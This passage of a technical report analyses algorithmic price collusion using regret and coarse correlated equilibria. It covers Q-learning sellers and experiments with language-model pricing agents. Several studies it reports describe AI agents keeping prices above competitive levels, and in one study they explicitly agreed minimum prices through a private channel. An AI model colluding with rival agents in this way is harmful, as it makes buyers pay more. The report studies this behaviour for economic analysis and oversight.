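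Suppose a seller's true sales are $a-bp+gp'$, where $p'$ is its rival's price. If the rival's price has tended to rise by $r$ whenever the seller's own price rose by 1, the fitted line has a slope of $-(b-gr)$ instead of $-b$. With a positive $r$, the seller loses few customers when it raises its price, because its rival has usually become dearer too. It wrongly concludes that buyers care little about price. If two identical sellers make this error to the same degree, they settle at

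$$p=\frac{a}{2b-g(1+r)} .$$

In one of Wu and Zeevi's examples, $a=2.5$, $b=1$ and $g=0.4$. With no correlation, the price is 1.56, which is the competitive price. With $r=0.5$ it is 1.79, and with $r=1$ it is 2.08, the monopoly price. With $r=-0.5$ it is 1.39, so the same error can push prices below the competitive level.

The value of $r$ depends on chance events in each run. Wu and Zeevi prove that if the sellers' exploration fades, but not too quickly, average prices converge to a limit that can differ from run to run. In their simulations, most limits were above the competitive price when the two sellers explored at the same rate, but the limits clustered around that price when one seller explored much more than the other. The seller that explores more learns to respond well to its rival, while the other generally keeps losing profit. Both therefore have a reason to explore more, and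 if they never stop exploring, prices become competitive.

Wu and Zeevi compare these sellers with informed ones, which include the rival's price in their demand model. When an informed seller competes with one that ignores its rival's price, prices converge to the competitive level and the informed seller earns the competitive profit. The other seller earns less because it has to keep experimenting. Wu and Zeevi conclude that using rivals' prices is the better strategy, and that the high prices in their model are "failures to learn".

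Wu and Zeevi's proofs require exploration to be strong relative to the effect of the missing prices, although the simulations converged even when exploration was far weaker. More importantly, their comparison assumes that sellers without rivals' prices explore permanently. Two uninformed sellers that both explored sparingly would often earn more than two informed ones. Wu and Zeevi argue that this outcome would be unstable, because either seller could gain by exploring more.

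### What regret reveals about these prices

The foresight and error accounts give different reasons why sellers don't undercut, but in both, the resulting prices fail the no-regret condition. Suppose two sellers in the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues charge the monopoly price of 1.93 in every round. The table shows what one of them would have earned per round at other fixed prices if its rival's prices had stayed the same.

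| Fixed price | 1.47 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.412 | 0.389 | 0.338 |

The best fixed price is 1.66, so external regret is 0.074 per round, more than a fifth of what the seller earned. Even the competitive price of 1.47 would have earned more than the monopoly price. At the more typical collusive price of 1.78, regret is 0.031.

The same is true of any constant price above the competitive level. If each seller charges one price throughout, a price that would earn a seller more in one round would also earn it more in every round, so the record is a CCE only if the prices are a one-shot Nash equilibrium. Prices were constant in 64 percent of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. In the two-price UCB example, each seller's regret approaches 3.5 per round, since always charging 0.2 against a rival at 0.5 would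 have earned 16 instead of 12.5. UCB guarantees vanishing regret when the profit from each price comes from a fixed distribution, but the distribution need not stay fixed when the rival is also learning. Hartline notes more generally that such prices may be equilibria of the repeated game but not of a single round.

These simulations are therefore poor evidence that no-regret learners collude. In the CCEs with high prices, prices must vary together in a particular way, and none of these programs was shown to produce that pattern.

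However, both foresight and error can produce large regret. A seller that actually charged 1.66 throughout would earn only 0.237 once its rival had learned the best reply, below its monopoly-price profit of 0.338. Calvano and colleagues took the rival's reactions into account and calculated that their programs gave up only 0.2 percent of profit. By that measure, the programs made almost no error, although their external regret was large.

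### Training time, symmetry and new rivals

The most common objection to the foresight account is that learning takes too long. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train software in simulated markets first. They chose a slow method because it has few settings to adjust, and they expect other methods to learn faster. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that programs that adapt how much they explore converge quickly to prices that resemble collusion. It also criticises the earlier experiments for relying on stable strategies and unrealistic symmetry between sellers.

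Symmetry between sellers matters most if collusion comes from learning errors. UCB sellers need similar records to keep their price choices synchronized, and mixing UCB with other algorithms lowered prices in tests by Bichler and colleagues. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, unequal exploration was enough to remove the near-monopoly outcomes. Collusion sustained by learned punishment seems less sensitive to asymmetry, at least when sellers differ only in costs. When Calvano and colleagues halved one seller's cost, the profit gain fell only from 85 to 76 percent. They acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same kind.

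Another problem with training in advance is that a program learns to coordinate with one particular partner. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) examined whether collusive strategies carry over from training to the market. It found that the programs overfit to the rivals they had trained with, and according to Bichler and colleagues, collusion broke down in the new environment.

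Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they paired trained programs with new partners, and the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. But profits recovered when the programs were allowed to continue learning, even without random exploration. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than the original pairs. In a real market, that recovery could still take tens of thousands of rounds.

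Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that collusion could survive the move to the market, without further learning between the same partners, when the programs' strategies were restricted so that they had less room to overfit. Firms could achieve this by coordinating parts of their software's design while training their programs separately. The high prices would then depend on an arrangement between the firms as well as on what the programs learned.

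## How language-model agents and deployed pricing software behave

Large language models avoid the slow training that is the main practical objection to the Q-learning experiments. A seller can give a model its sales records, tell it to maximise profit, and get a plausible price at once. But nobody specified the rule the model uses to adjust prices, so only experiments can show whether it behaves like a mean-based learner, a far-sighted one, or one that misestimates the profit from a lower price.

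### Two GPT-4 sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. They first tested five models as monopolists and chose GPT-4, the only one that found the monopoly price.

In each of 300 rounds, a GPT-4 agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written in the previous round, because the model otherwise retains nothing between rounds. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions did not describe the demand curve, suggest cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a program.

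Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different prices. In the first version, they added that it should not "undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive exploration and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were clearly higher with the first, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55 percent.

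Agents given either version said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the second version did not tell them anything new. Another added instruction, to prefer earlier profits to later ones, should weaken collusion that depends on foresight, but it left the average price at 1.69. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version, the average price was 1.79.

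The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of some 88,000 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid, and agents with the first version wrote more of these sentences. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and asked it for a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials. Inserting plans to undercut instead lowered it by 0.038.

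So the plans influence the prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The test does not show that fear of price wars accounts for most of the markup.

Fish and colleagues also estimated how the agents reacted to each other. The reactions were consistent with reward and punishment, but weak. With the first version, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round. On these estimates, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.61 would eventually see its rival's price fall by only about 0.04, and would still earn more than before. The agents may therefore have overestimated how much their rivals would retaliate. But the estimates average over the price changes that happened to occur, and a large deliberate cut, like those Calvano and colleagues forced on their programs,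 might provoke a stronger response.

### What the seller sees and whom it faces

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are an easy case for coordination. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the pairing in the same market, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers. They told "patient" agents to weigh future profits with a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents to ignore them. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

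| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | 1.47 | 2% |
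| Two patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Prices did not settle in the two Q-learning conditions or with five sellers, so the table gives the lowest price in the final round for those. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and so report a difference of only 3 percent for five sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the last three rows use the competitive price for the actual number of sellers under the same demand. With this correction, extra sellers weaken collusion less than the original figures suggest. Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price for a market of three.

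The agents' patience mattered a great deal here, whereas instructing GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits made no difference. But that instruction was mild, while a discount factor of zero tells an agent to disregard the future altogether. When a patient agent faced a myopic one, the patient agent settled at a price of 1.65 and the myopic one at 1.60 in a typical run. These prices are close to the 1.64 and 1.55 in the earlier example of commitment in this market. A patient agent could keep prices up in this way without ever punishing its rival.

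How a seller connects the model to its market can matter more than its rival's patience. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in an all-or-nothing market with a cost of 0.10 and a monopoly price of 0.36. In one set-up, the agent named a price every round after reading a full record that included its rival's prices. Two such agents left buyers only 15 percent of the gains from trade, so the average price was about 0.32. In the other, the agent saw only a summary of its own results and chose a probability for each price, to use for the next 25 or 50 rounds, and buyers kept 95 percent of the gains.

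To find out which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the logit market, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the markup over the competitive price, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Markups should fall in this way whether agents use foresight or simply imitate, because an agent needs to see its rival's price to punish a cut or copy an increase.

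The agent in the high-price set-up also did poorly against a rival that learned quickly. The rival followed a standard learning rule, using the agent's visible prices to work out what every price would have earned. It priced a step or two below the agent and took 71 percent of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. This result is consistent with the case for competitive learning, but a single pairing cannot establish it.

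### Markets with several model families

Competing firms may buy their models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case in a four-seller logit market, using the cheapest model from each of four companies at its lowest reasoning setting. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

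| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The figure for GPT is negative because prices in 14 of its 20 runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, not because the agents competed. Four of the Gemini runs stayed at the agents' opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. In both cases, every seller would have earned more if all had charged less, so no theory of profitable collusion accounts for these prices. They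 are better evidence that the agents failed to learn.

Mixing models had no clear overall effect. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily explain. Lee describes the market with one of each model as significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, but no mixing effect remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

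In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices after about half of new undercuts. Later they did so only about a fifth of the time. A seller could then usually undercut them without triggering further cuts, and in mixed markets some did. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini set the highest opening prices and helped keep the market price up, but sellers a few cents below it took much of the benefit. High prices here seem to have lasted mainly because most agents had stopped trying to undercut, and less because rivals punished cuts.

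Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market. According to Lee's summary, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents choose quantities of two goods for two firms with different costs. Each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply, although the agents could not communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tries to replicate the result, emphasises that the agents kept a memory of earlier rounds. It is hard to infer the agents' regret from specialisation alone, because leaving a market is a firm's best reply if its rival produces enough of the good to push the price below the firm's own cost.

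Results also differ by model in other kinds of market. In double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and consistently priced above the competitive level. When the two models sold in the same market, trade prices ended just below that level.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each try to maximise their own profit. The agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they were given a private channel. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Anthropic does not report price levels, the number of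 runs or the agents' regret. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because identical sellers in a competitive Bertrand market also charge the same price.

Anthropic also observed that copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their code branch. Copies that price alike could get stuck at high prices, as two UCB programs do. But acting alike doesn't always lead to cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time.

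### Whether these agents have low regret

Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues and Lee report prices and profits rather than regret. The most direct measurements of regret come from outside pricing. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) gave models a series of decisions and told them after each one what every option would have earned. Their regret per decision shrank over time for many payoff sequences, including some that an adversary might choose, and it often shrank in repeated games too. The models can evidently achieve low regret with full feedback, but a seller that does not know the demand curve gets much less feedback.

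*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests models in a setting closer to a real market, where they compete for customers against programs that adapt to their past offers. Its regret efficiency score compares each model with an ideal seller facing the same competition. The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.310. Claude Opus 4.6 earned more in total but scored 0.295, because the ideal seller in its place would have earned even more. The ideal seller appears to make the best offer in every auction. External regret is measured against the best fixed price, a much easier standard, so the low scores do not mean that external regret was high.

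Bichler and colleagues used external regret as one of four criteria for choosing the version of their summary-based agent that set prices for 25 rounds at a time. Two copies of that version priced competitively. To understand the agent, they built a simple rule that imitates how it revises prices. Certain predictable sequences of rival prices would leave this rule with regret that never vanishes. An agent can therefore do well against ordinary rivals without being a no-regret learner.

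Sellers whose prices settled above the competitive level must have had external regret, as in the Q-learning experiments. The table shows how much more they would have earned per round by charging a lower fixed price.

| Market | Actual profit | At a lower fixed price | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues: two patient agents at 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.364 | 11% |
| Lee: four agents at the monopoly price | 0.20 | 0.34 | 70% |
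| Bichler and colleagues: four agents at 0.36 | 65 | 247 | 280% |

The last row comes from a single run in which four Gemini agents, each with a full record of prices, held the monopoly price from round 74 onward. Regret in that run is 182 per round, far more than slow learning by exponential weights would allow. Short runs could explain part of such regret, because even with full information and 21 prices, exponential weights guarantees only that regret after 300 rounds is below about 52 per round in the market of Bichler and colleagues.

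Regret can also be high when prices change. In another run by Bichler and colleagues, one agent charged 0.36 throughout the last 100 rounds. The other charged the same price in two thirds of those rounds and one step less in the rest. The first earned about 87 per round and could have earned 234 by always charging two steps less. The second earned 169 and could have earned 247.

The upper limits on average prices in a CCE of the simple Bertrand market can be used as a quick check for regret in runs with less regular prices. Scaled to this market, the limits are 0.29 with two sellers and 0.21 with three. Two full-record Gemini agents averaged about 0.32, so at least one of them must have had regret. With three such agents, prices repeatedly fell and recovered, averaging 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, which is also above the limit.

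One two-seller run does fall below it. The agent that could not see its rival's prices followed them up and down, and the market price averaged 0.26. Low regret is possible at that average, but the average alone does not show that either seller had low regret.

All of these runs are far too short for a theorem about vanishing regret to constrain the agents' behaviour much, and how the agents start may matter more than how they eventually behave. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) models this situation. Sellers first train pricing strategies with no time limit, then choose a starting strategy and a way of adapting it over a limited number of rounds. The paper examines whether rational choices at that second stage can produce collusive prices.

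Choosing the model and the instructions plays a similar role for a seller that uses a language model. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing sellers different versions of their instructions, the seller with the second version charged less and earned more than its rival. This does not prove that switching to the second version is profitable, because a seller would have to compare its profit with what it would have earned if both sellers had used the first.

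### Petrol stations and advertisers

Evidence from real markets covers much longer periods, but researchers usually cannot see the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations. They did not know which stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, then compared margins before and after adoption. Lee reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did.

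A general rise in costs or demand would not easily explain this comparison, because its effect should also have appeared where only one station adopted the software. The comparison also gives little support to the arguments by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues and by Brown and MacKay that prices can rise when only one seller learns or reprices quickly. Either effect could still occur elsewhere, since a station without software may not price the way these theories require.

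Several mechanisms could produce the same rise in margins when both stations adopt pricing software. The programs might learn to punish price cuts, make correlated errors, or follow rules that their supplier designed to avoid price wars. Margins alone are not enough to identify the mechanism or to calculate regret, which depends on how many customers a station would have gained at a lower price.

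Other field studies have the same limitation. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. According to Fish and colleagues, Adams and colleagues (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But firms that adopt such software may differ from others in many ways, and higher markups could also come from better estimates of demand.

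Regret has received more direct attention in online advertising, where a bidder's past auctions show how many clicks other bids would have won. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos analysed bids in Microsoft's search auctions. They did not know what a click was worth to each advertiser, and regret depends on that value. For a value $v$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, an advertiser's record is consistent with low regret if

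$$v\,\Delta P(b')-\Delta C(b')\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every fixed bid } b',$$

where $\Delta P(b')$ is the number of extra clicks per auction that the fixed bid would have won and $\Delta C(b')$ is the extra cost. The method finds all values of $v$ that satisfy these conditions and takes as its estimate the value that needs the least regret. By this reckoning, typical advertisers bid well below what a click was worth to them.

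The conditions can fail, because for some bidding records no value per click makes regret small. But a good fit is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, since the method picks the value that makes the advertiser look most successful. Anyone judging a seller from its prices without knowing its costs faces the same problem. The study also covers bidders, not sellers, and low regret among advertisers does not show whether some of them are jointly keeping bids down.

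A study that recorded every seller's prices, costs and demand could measure each seller's regret, which neither the field evidence nor most of the experiments can do. High prices with large regret would point to foresight, faulty learning or one seller's commitment. Worry about no-regret learning itself would be justified by high prices and low external regret for every seller, in a run long enough for the regret guarantee to be meaningful.

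## Which equilibrium training selects, and who outside the game pays

A CCE limits only what each player could gain by committing to a fixed action. Buyers don't set prices, so in a pricing game the condition doesn't include what they pay. In an auction, it doesn't include the revenue of an auctioneer who has announced the rules and collects the winning bid.

When programs learn separately, the CCE they approach depends on their algorithms and learning rates, and it may be one that nobody chose. Some training methods instead compute a CCE centrally, using a selection rule chosen by a designer. If the rule counts only the players' payoffs, and the players gain by harming outsiders, it will favour the CCEs that harm outsiders.

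### How training methods choose

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, introduced joint policy-space response oracles (JPSRO), a method for games with too many possible strategies to list. It starts with one strategy per player and repeats three steps:

1. It estimates what each player earns under every combination of the strategies found so far.
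2. A component called the meta-solver picks a joint distribution over those combinations, such as a CCE of the resulting payoff table.
3. Each player trains a new strategy that does as well as possible against the others' part of that distribution, and the new strategies join the table.

The process stops when no player can find a strategy that improves on the distribution. With a CCE meta-solver, the result is provably a CCE of the full game, but reaching it could take exponential time in the worst case.

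The selection happens in step 2. One meta-solver maximises "welfare", the sum of the players' payoffs. A linear programme can do this, but several CCEs may tie for the highest sum. Another maximises entropy, which spreads probability over the combinations as evenly as the CCE conditions allow. This gives a single answer but is harder to compute, so Marris and colleagues propose maximising the Gini impurity, a similar measure of evenness that is easier to maximise. They also test a rule that picks a random corner of the set of CCEs.

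In Sheriff, one of the games used to test JPSRO, a smuggler tries to bring in contraband, and a sheriff can either search for it or take a bribe. JPSRO found the highest total payoff for the two players. This measure of "welfare" leaves out any harm the contraband might do to other people, because they aren't players in the game.

A later system, the neural equilibrium solver, makes the choice of objective explicit. Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, trained a neural network to go straight from a payoff table to an approximate equilibrium. Leaving aside a term for how exact the equilibrium must be, it maximises

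$$\mu\sum_a\sigma(a)W(a)-\sum_a\sigma(a)\ln\frac{\sigma(a)}{\hat\sigma(a)}$$

subject to the CCE conditions. Here $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$, $\hat\sigma$ is a target distribution, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The user supplies $W$. It could be the players' total payoff, but it could just as well include what buyers gain or lose, and the problem would be no harder to solve.

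Competing sellers normally lack the shared payoff data and the coordination that these methods need, but a firm that trained pricing agents for several sellers at once might have both.

### A market with three prices

A small version of the market from the start of the report shows how much the objective can matter. Costs and demand are the same, but the two sellers can charge only 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. At these prices, the sellers' combined profit is 9, 16 or 25 respectively, and buyers' surplus (what the good is worth to them minus what they pay) is 40.5, 32 or 12.5. Both sellers charging 0.1 is again the only one-shot Nash equilibrium and the only CE.

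If the objective depends only on the price buyers pay, it is enough to consider CCEs in which both sellers always charge the same price, by the conversion that Maiti and colleagues used. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that both charge 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Each seller earns $4.5a+8b+12.5c$ on average, and no fixed price may earn more:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{always }0.1:&\quad 4.5a+9b+9c\le 4.5a+8b+12.5c, &&\text{or } b\le 3.5c\\
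\text{always }0.2:&\quad 8b+16c\le 4.5a+8b+12.5c, &&\text{or } 3.5c\le 4.5a\\
\text{always }0.5:&\quad 12.5c\le 4.5a+8b+12.5c, &&\text{which always holds.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second condition limits how often both sellers can charge 0.5, because they must charge 0.1 often enough to make a constant price of 0.2 unattractive. The table compares four ways of choosing among the CCEs. The entropy rule applies to all nine price combinations, including those in which the sellers charge different prices.

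| Objective | Average lowest price | Profit per seller | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 0.33 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 42.8 |
| Entropy | 0.21 | 7.0 | 32.5 | 46.5 |
| Profit plus half of buyers' surplus | 0.24 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Profit plus all of buyers' surplus | 0.10 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

In the profit-maximising equilibrium, both sellers charge 0.1 in seven rounds out of sixteen and 0.5 in the other nine. Compared with the competitive price, the sellers together gain 9 and buyers lose 15.75. Giving buyers' surplus the same weight as profit removes the price increase entirely, as does any weight above about 0.70. A weight below about 0.28 leaves the profit-maximising choice unchanged.

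The entropy rule doesn't use profit as a criterion, yet it doubles the average price. The competitive outcome puts all the probability on one combination of prices, which is as far from an even spread as possible. Every other CCE in this market has a higher average price, so a rule that is neutral between the players can still make buyers pay more.

### Gains from taking turns

Economists have also studied coarse correlation as a way for players to do better than in a Nash equilibrium. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) studies a class of symmetric two-player games with quadratic payoffs, in which a CE cannot improve on the Nash payoffs but a CCE can. The paper shows that the CCE with the highest total payoff can be achieved by randomizing between only two combinations of actions. Its applications include duopolies in which firms choose quantities, and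 the provision of public goods.

For example, suppose two firms have economies of scale. The price is 2 minus their total output, and making $q$ units costs a firm $q-0.2q^2$. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 0.385 units and earns 0.118, and the price is 1.23. If a mediator instead tosses a coin each round to decide which firm makes 0.625 units while the other makes nothing, each firm's average profit rises to 0.156, because one large production run is cheaper than two small ones and total output is lower.

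A firm told to make nothing would prefer to make about 0.23 units, so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium (CE). But a firm that committed beforehand to one output could earn at most 0.148, less than it expects from the coin toss, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It gives the firms the highest joint profit the market allows, and buyers pay 1.38 instead of 1.23.

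With public goods, outsiders may gain instead. *Improving Abatement Levels and Welfare by Coarse Correlation in an Environmental Game* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2019) studies a standard model in which countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each country bears the cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with the others, so in the Nash equilibrium they cut too little. Coarse correlation can improve substantially on that outcome. People downwind of the countries in the game would presumably benefit too. So whether outsiders should welcome a CCE that is better for the players depends on where the players' gains come from.

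### How hard it is to steer learners to the best equilibrium

Finding the CCE with the highest total payoff is easy for a central computer with the full payoff table. Getting no-regret learners to reach it quickly can be much harder. In each round, the learners choose their actions independently given the history of play. After $T$ rounds, their average play is therefore a mixture of $T$ distributions, in each of which the learners' actions are independent.

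*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) studies how many such distributions a near-optimal CCE requires in a two-player game with $n$ actions each. A mixture of $n$ is always enough, and a linear programme finds it. But finding a near-optimal mixture of only $n^{1-\epsilon}$ distributions, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, is NP-hard when the required precision grows with the size of the game. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can, in every game, bring learners close to the best CCE in far fewer than $n$ rounds, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully. The result also covers objectives such as a single player's payoff.

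The theorem offers buyers little protection. With 100 prices, it applies to runs much shorter than 100 rounds, whereas pricing programs may run for thousands. It is also a worst-case result, and pricing games can be easy. For example, the profit-maximising CCE in the three-price market mixes only two distributions, both sellers at 0.1 and both at 0.5. Sellers can also raise prices without reaching the most profitable CCE. The theorem does rule out a fast, general-purpose way to steer learners to the best outcome, whether the designer wants to help sellers or buyers.

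The possible gain from selection varies widely between games. Monnot and Piliouras prove that in two-player games, the ratio between the best CCE and the best Nash equilibrium has no upper limit once one player has three actions. But when they generated a million random games with three actions per player, most ratios were small, and in many games the best CCE was no better than the best Nash equilibrium. Games where the best CCE was much better than the best Nash equilibrium rarely had a worst CCE that was much worse than the worst Nash equilibrium.

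### What a bound on total welfare leaves out

A well-known line of research gives a more favourable picture of no-regret learning. In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008), Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that, in many of the games they studied, the worst-case loss of total welfare is the same whether players merely minimise regret or reach a Nash equilibrium. They also allow for some players who behave arbitrarily.

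Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains why such bounds carry over. Let $W(s)$ be total welfare in outcome $s$, which must be at least the sum of the players' payoffs, and let $s^*$ be the best outcome. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every outcome $s$,

$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ \ge\ \lambda W(s^*)-\mu W(s).$$

The left side adds up what each player would get by switching alone to its part of the best outcome. In a CCE, no player gains on average from such a switch, because it is a commitment to one fixed action. Averaging over the CCE therefore gives

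$$\mathbb E[W(s)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_i u_i(s)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\Big]\ \ge\ \lambda W(s^*)-\mu\,\mathbb E[W(s)],$$

so average welfare is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best possible. The argument uses nothing about the players except the CCE condition, and so it also covers any record of play in which everyone's external regret vanishes.

The guaranteed share is one half in a class of games that includes firms choosing where to build facilities. For traffic networks in which each road's delay rises linearly with the number of drivers, the corresponding guarantee is that total delay is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

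These results are strong for a planner who cares only about total surplus. But a payment from one person to another leaves the total unchanged, so the bound doesn't limit the size of such payments. The simple market with unit demand is the extreme case. Total surplus is 1 at every price up to 1, so every CCE is fully efficient, including the one in which buyers pay 0.74 on average for a good they could have bought at cost.

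When higher prices also reduce sales, total surplus falls, but often by much less than buyers' surplus. Every CCE of the three-price market retains at least 86 percent of the highest possible total surplus. In the worst one, buyers lose 39 percent of the surplus they would have at the competitive price.

It also matters whose payoffs the total includes. In Roughgarden's auction example, it includes the seller's revenue as well as the bidders' payoffs. If $W$ were only the sellers' profit in a pricing game, a good welfare bound would hurt buyers, because it would guarantee the sellers a fixed share of the monopoly profit.

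### Auctions that cost the seller money

In a first-price auction, low bids help the bidders and hurt the auctioneer. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) works out how far revenue can fall when the bidders know each other's values. In every correlated equilibrium, revenue is at least the second-highest value. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, it can be as low as $1-2/e$ of that value, about 26 percent.

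The worst case is the collusive CCE of the simple Bertrand market, with bids in place of prices. Two bidders both value the item at 1. A winning bid of $x$ earns the bidder $1-x$, which is what a seller without costs earns from a sale at price $1-x$, so the two games have the same payoffs. In this equilibrium, both bidders always submit the same randomly drawn bid, and each wins half the time. On average, they keep 0.74 between them and the auctioneer receives 0.26. No welfare is lost, because someone who values the item at 1 always gets it. The elimination argument also applies, so on a fine grid of bids two mean-based learners would end up bidding close to 1.

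Total welfare can also fall when bidders value the item differently, because the item may go to someone who doesn't value it most. Feldman and colleagues prove that if nobody bids above their own value, a CCE achieves at least 81 percent of the highest possible welfare. Without that restriction, the figure is 63 percent. The guarantee for the auctioneer's share is much weaker.

Uncertainty about the item's value can reduce the auctioneer's revenue further. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2026) studies an item that is worth the same to every bidder but varies in value from one auction to the next. Suppose it is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two bidders both bid 0 when it is worthless and 1/3 when it is worth 1. Each earns 1/6 on average. A bidder could win every valuable item by always bidding slightly more than 1/3, but it would also pay for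 every worthless one, leaving an average profit just under 1/6. The bids are therefore a CCE, and the auctioneer receives a third of the item's average value.

The table gives the lowest possible revenue as a share of the item's average value. The first row uses Feldman and colleagues' formula, $1-n/e^{n-1}$, for $n$ bidders with the same known value. The other two rows use Zhang's results for a value spread evenly between 0 and 1.

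| Bidders | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known value, worst CCE | 26% | 59% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Uncertain value, worst CCE | 9% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Uncertain value, worst CE | 33% | 40% | 44% | 47% |

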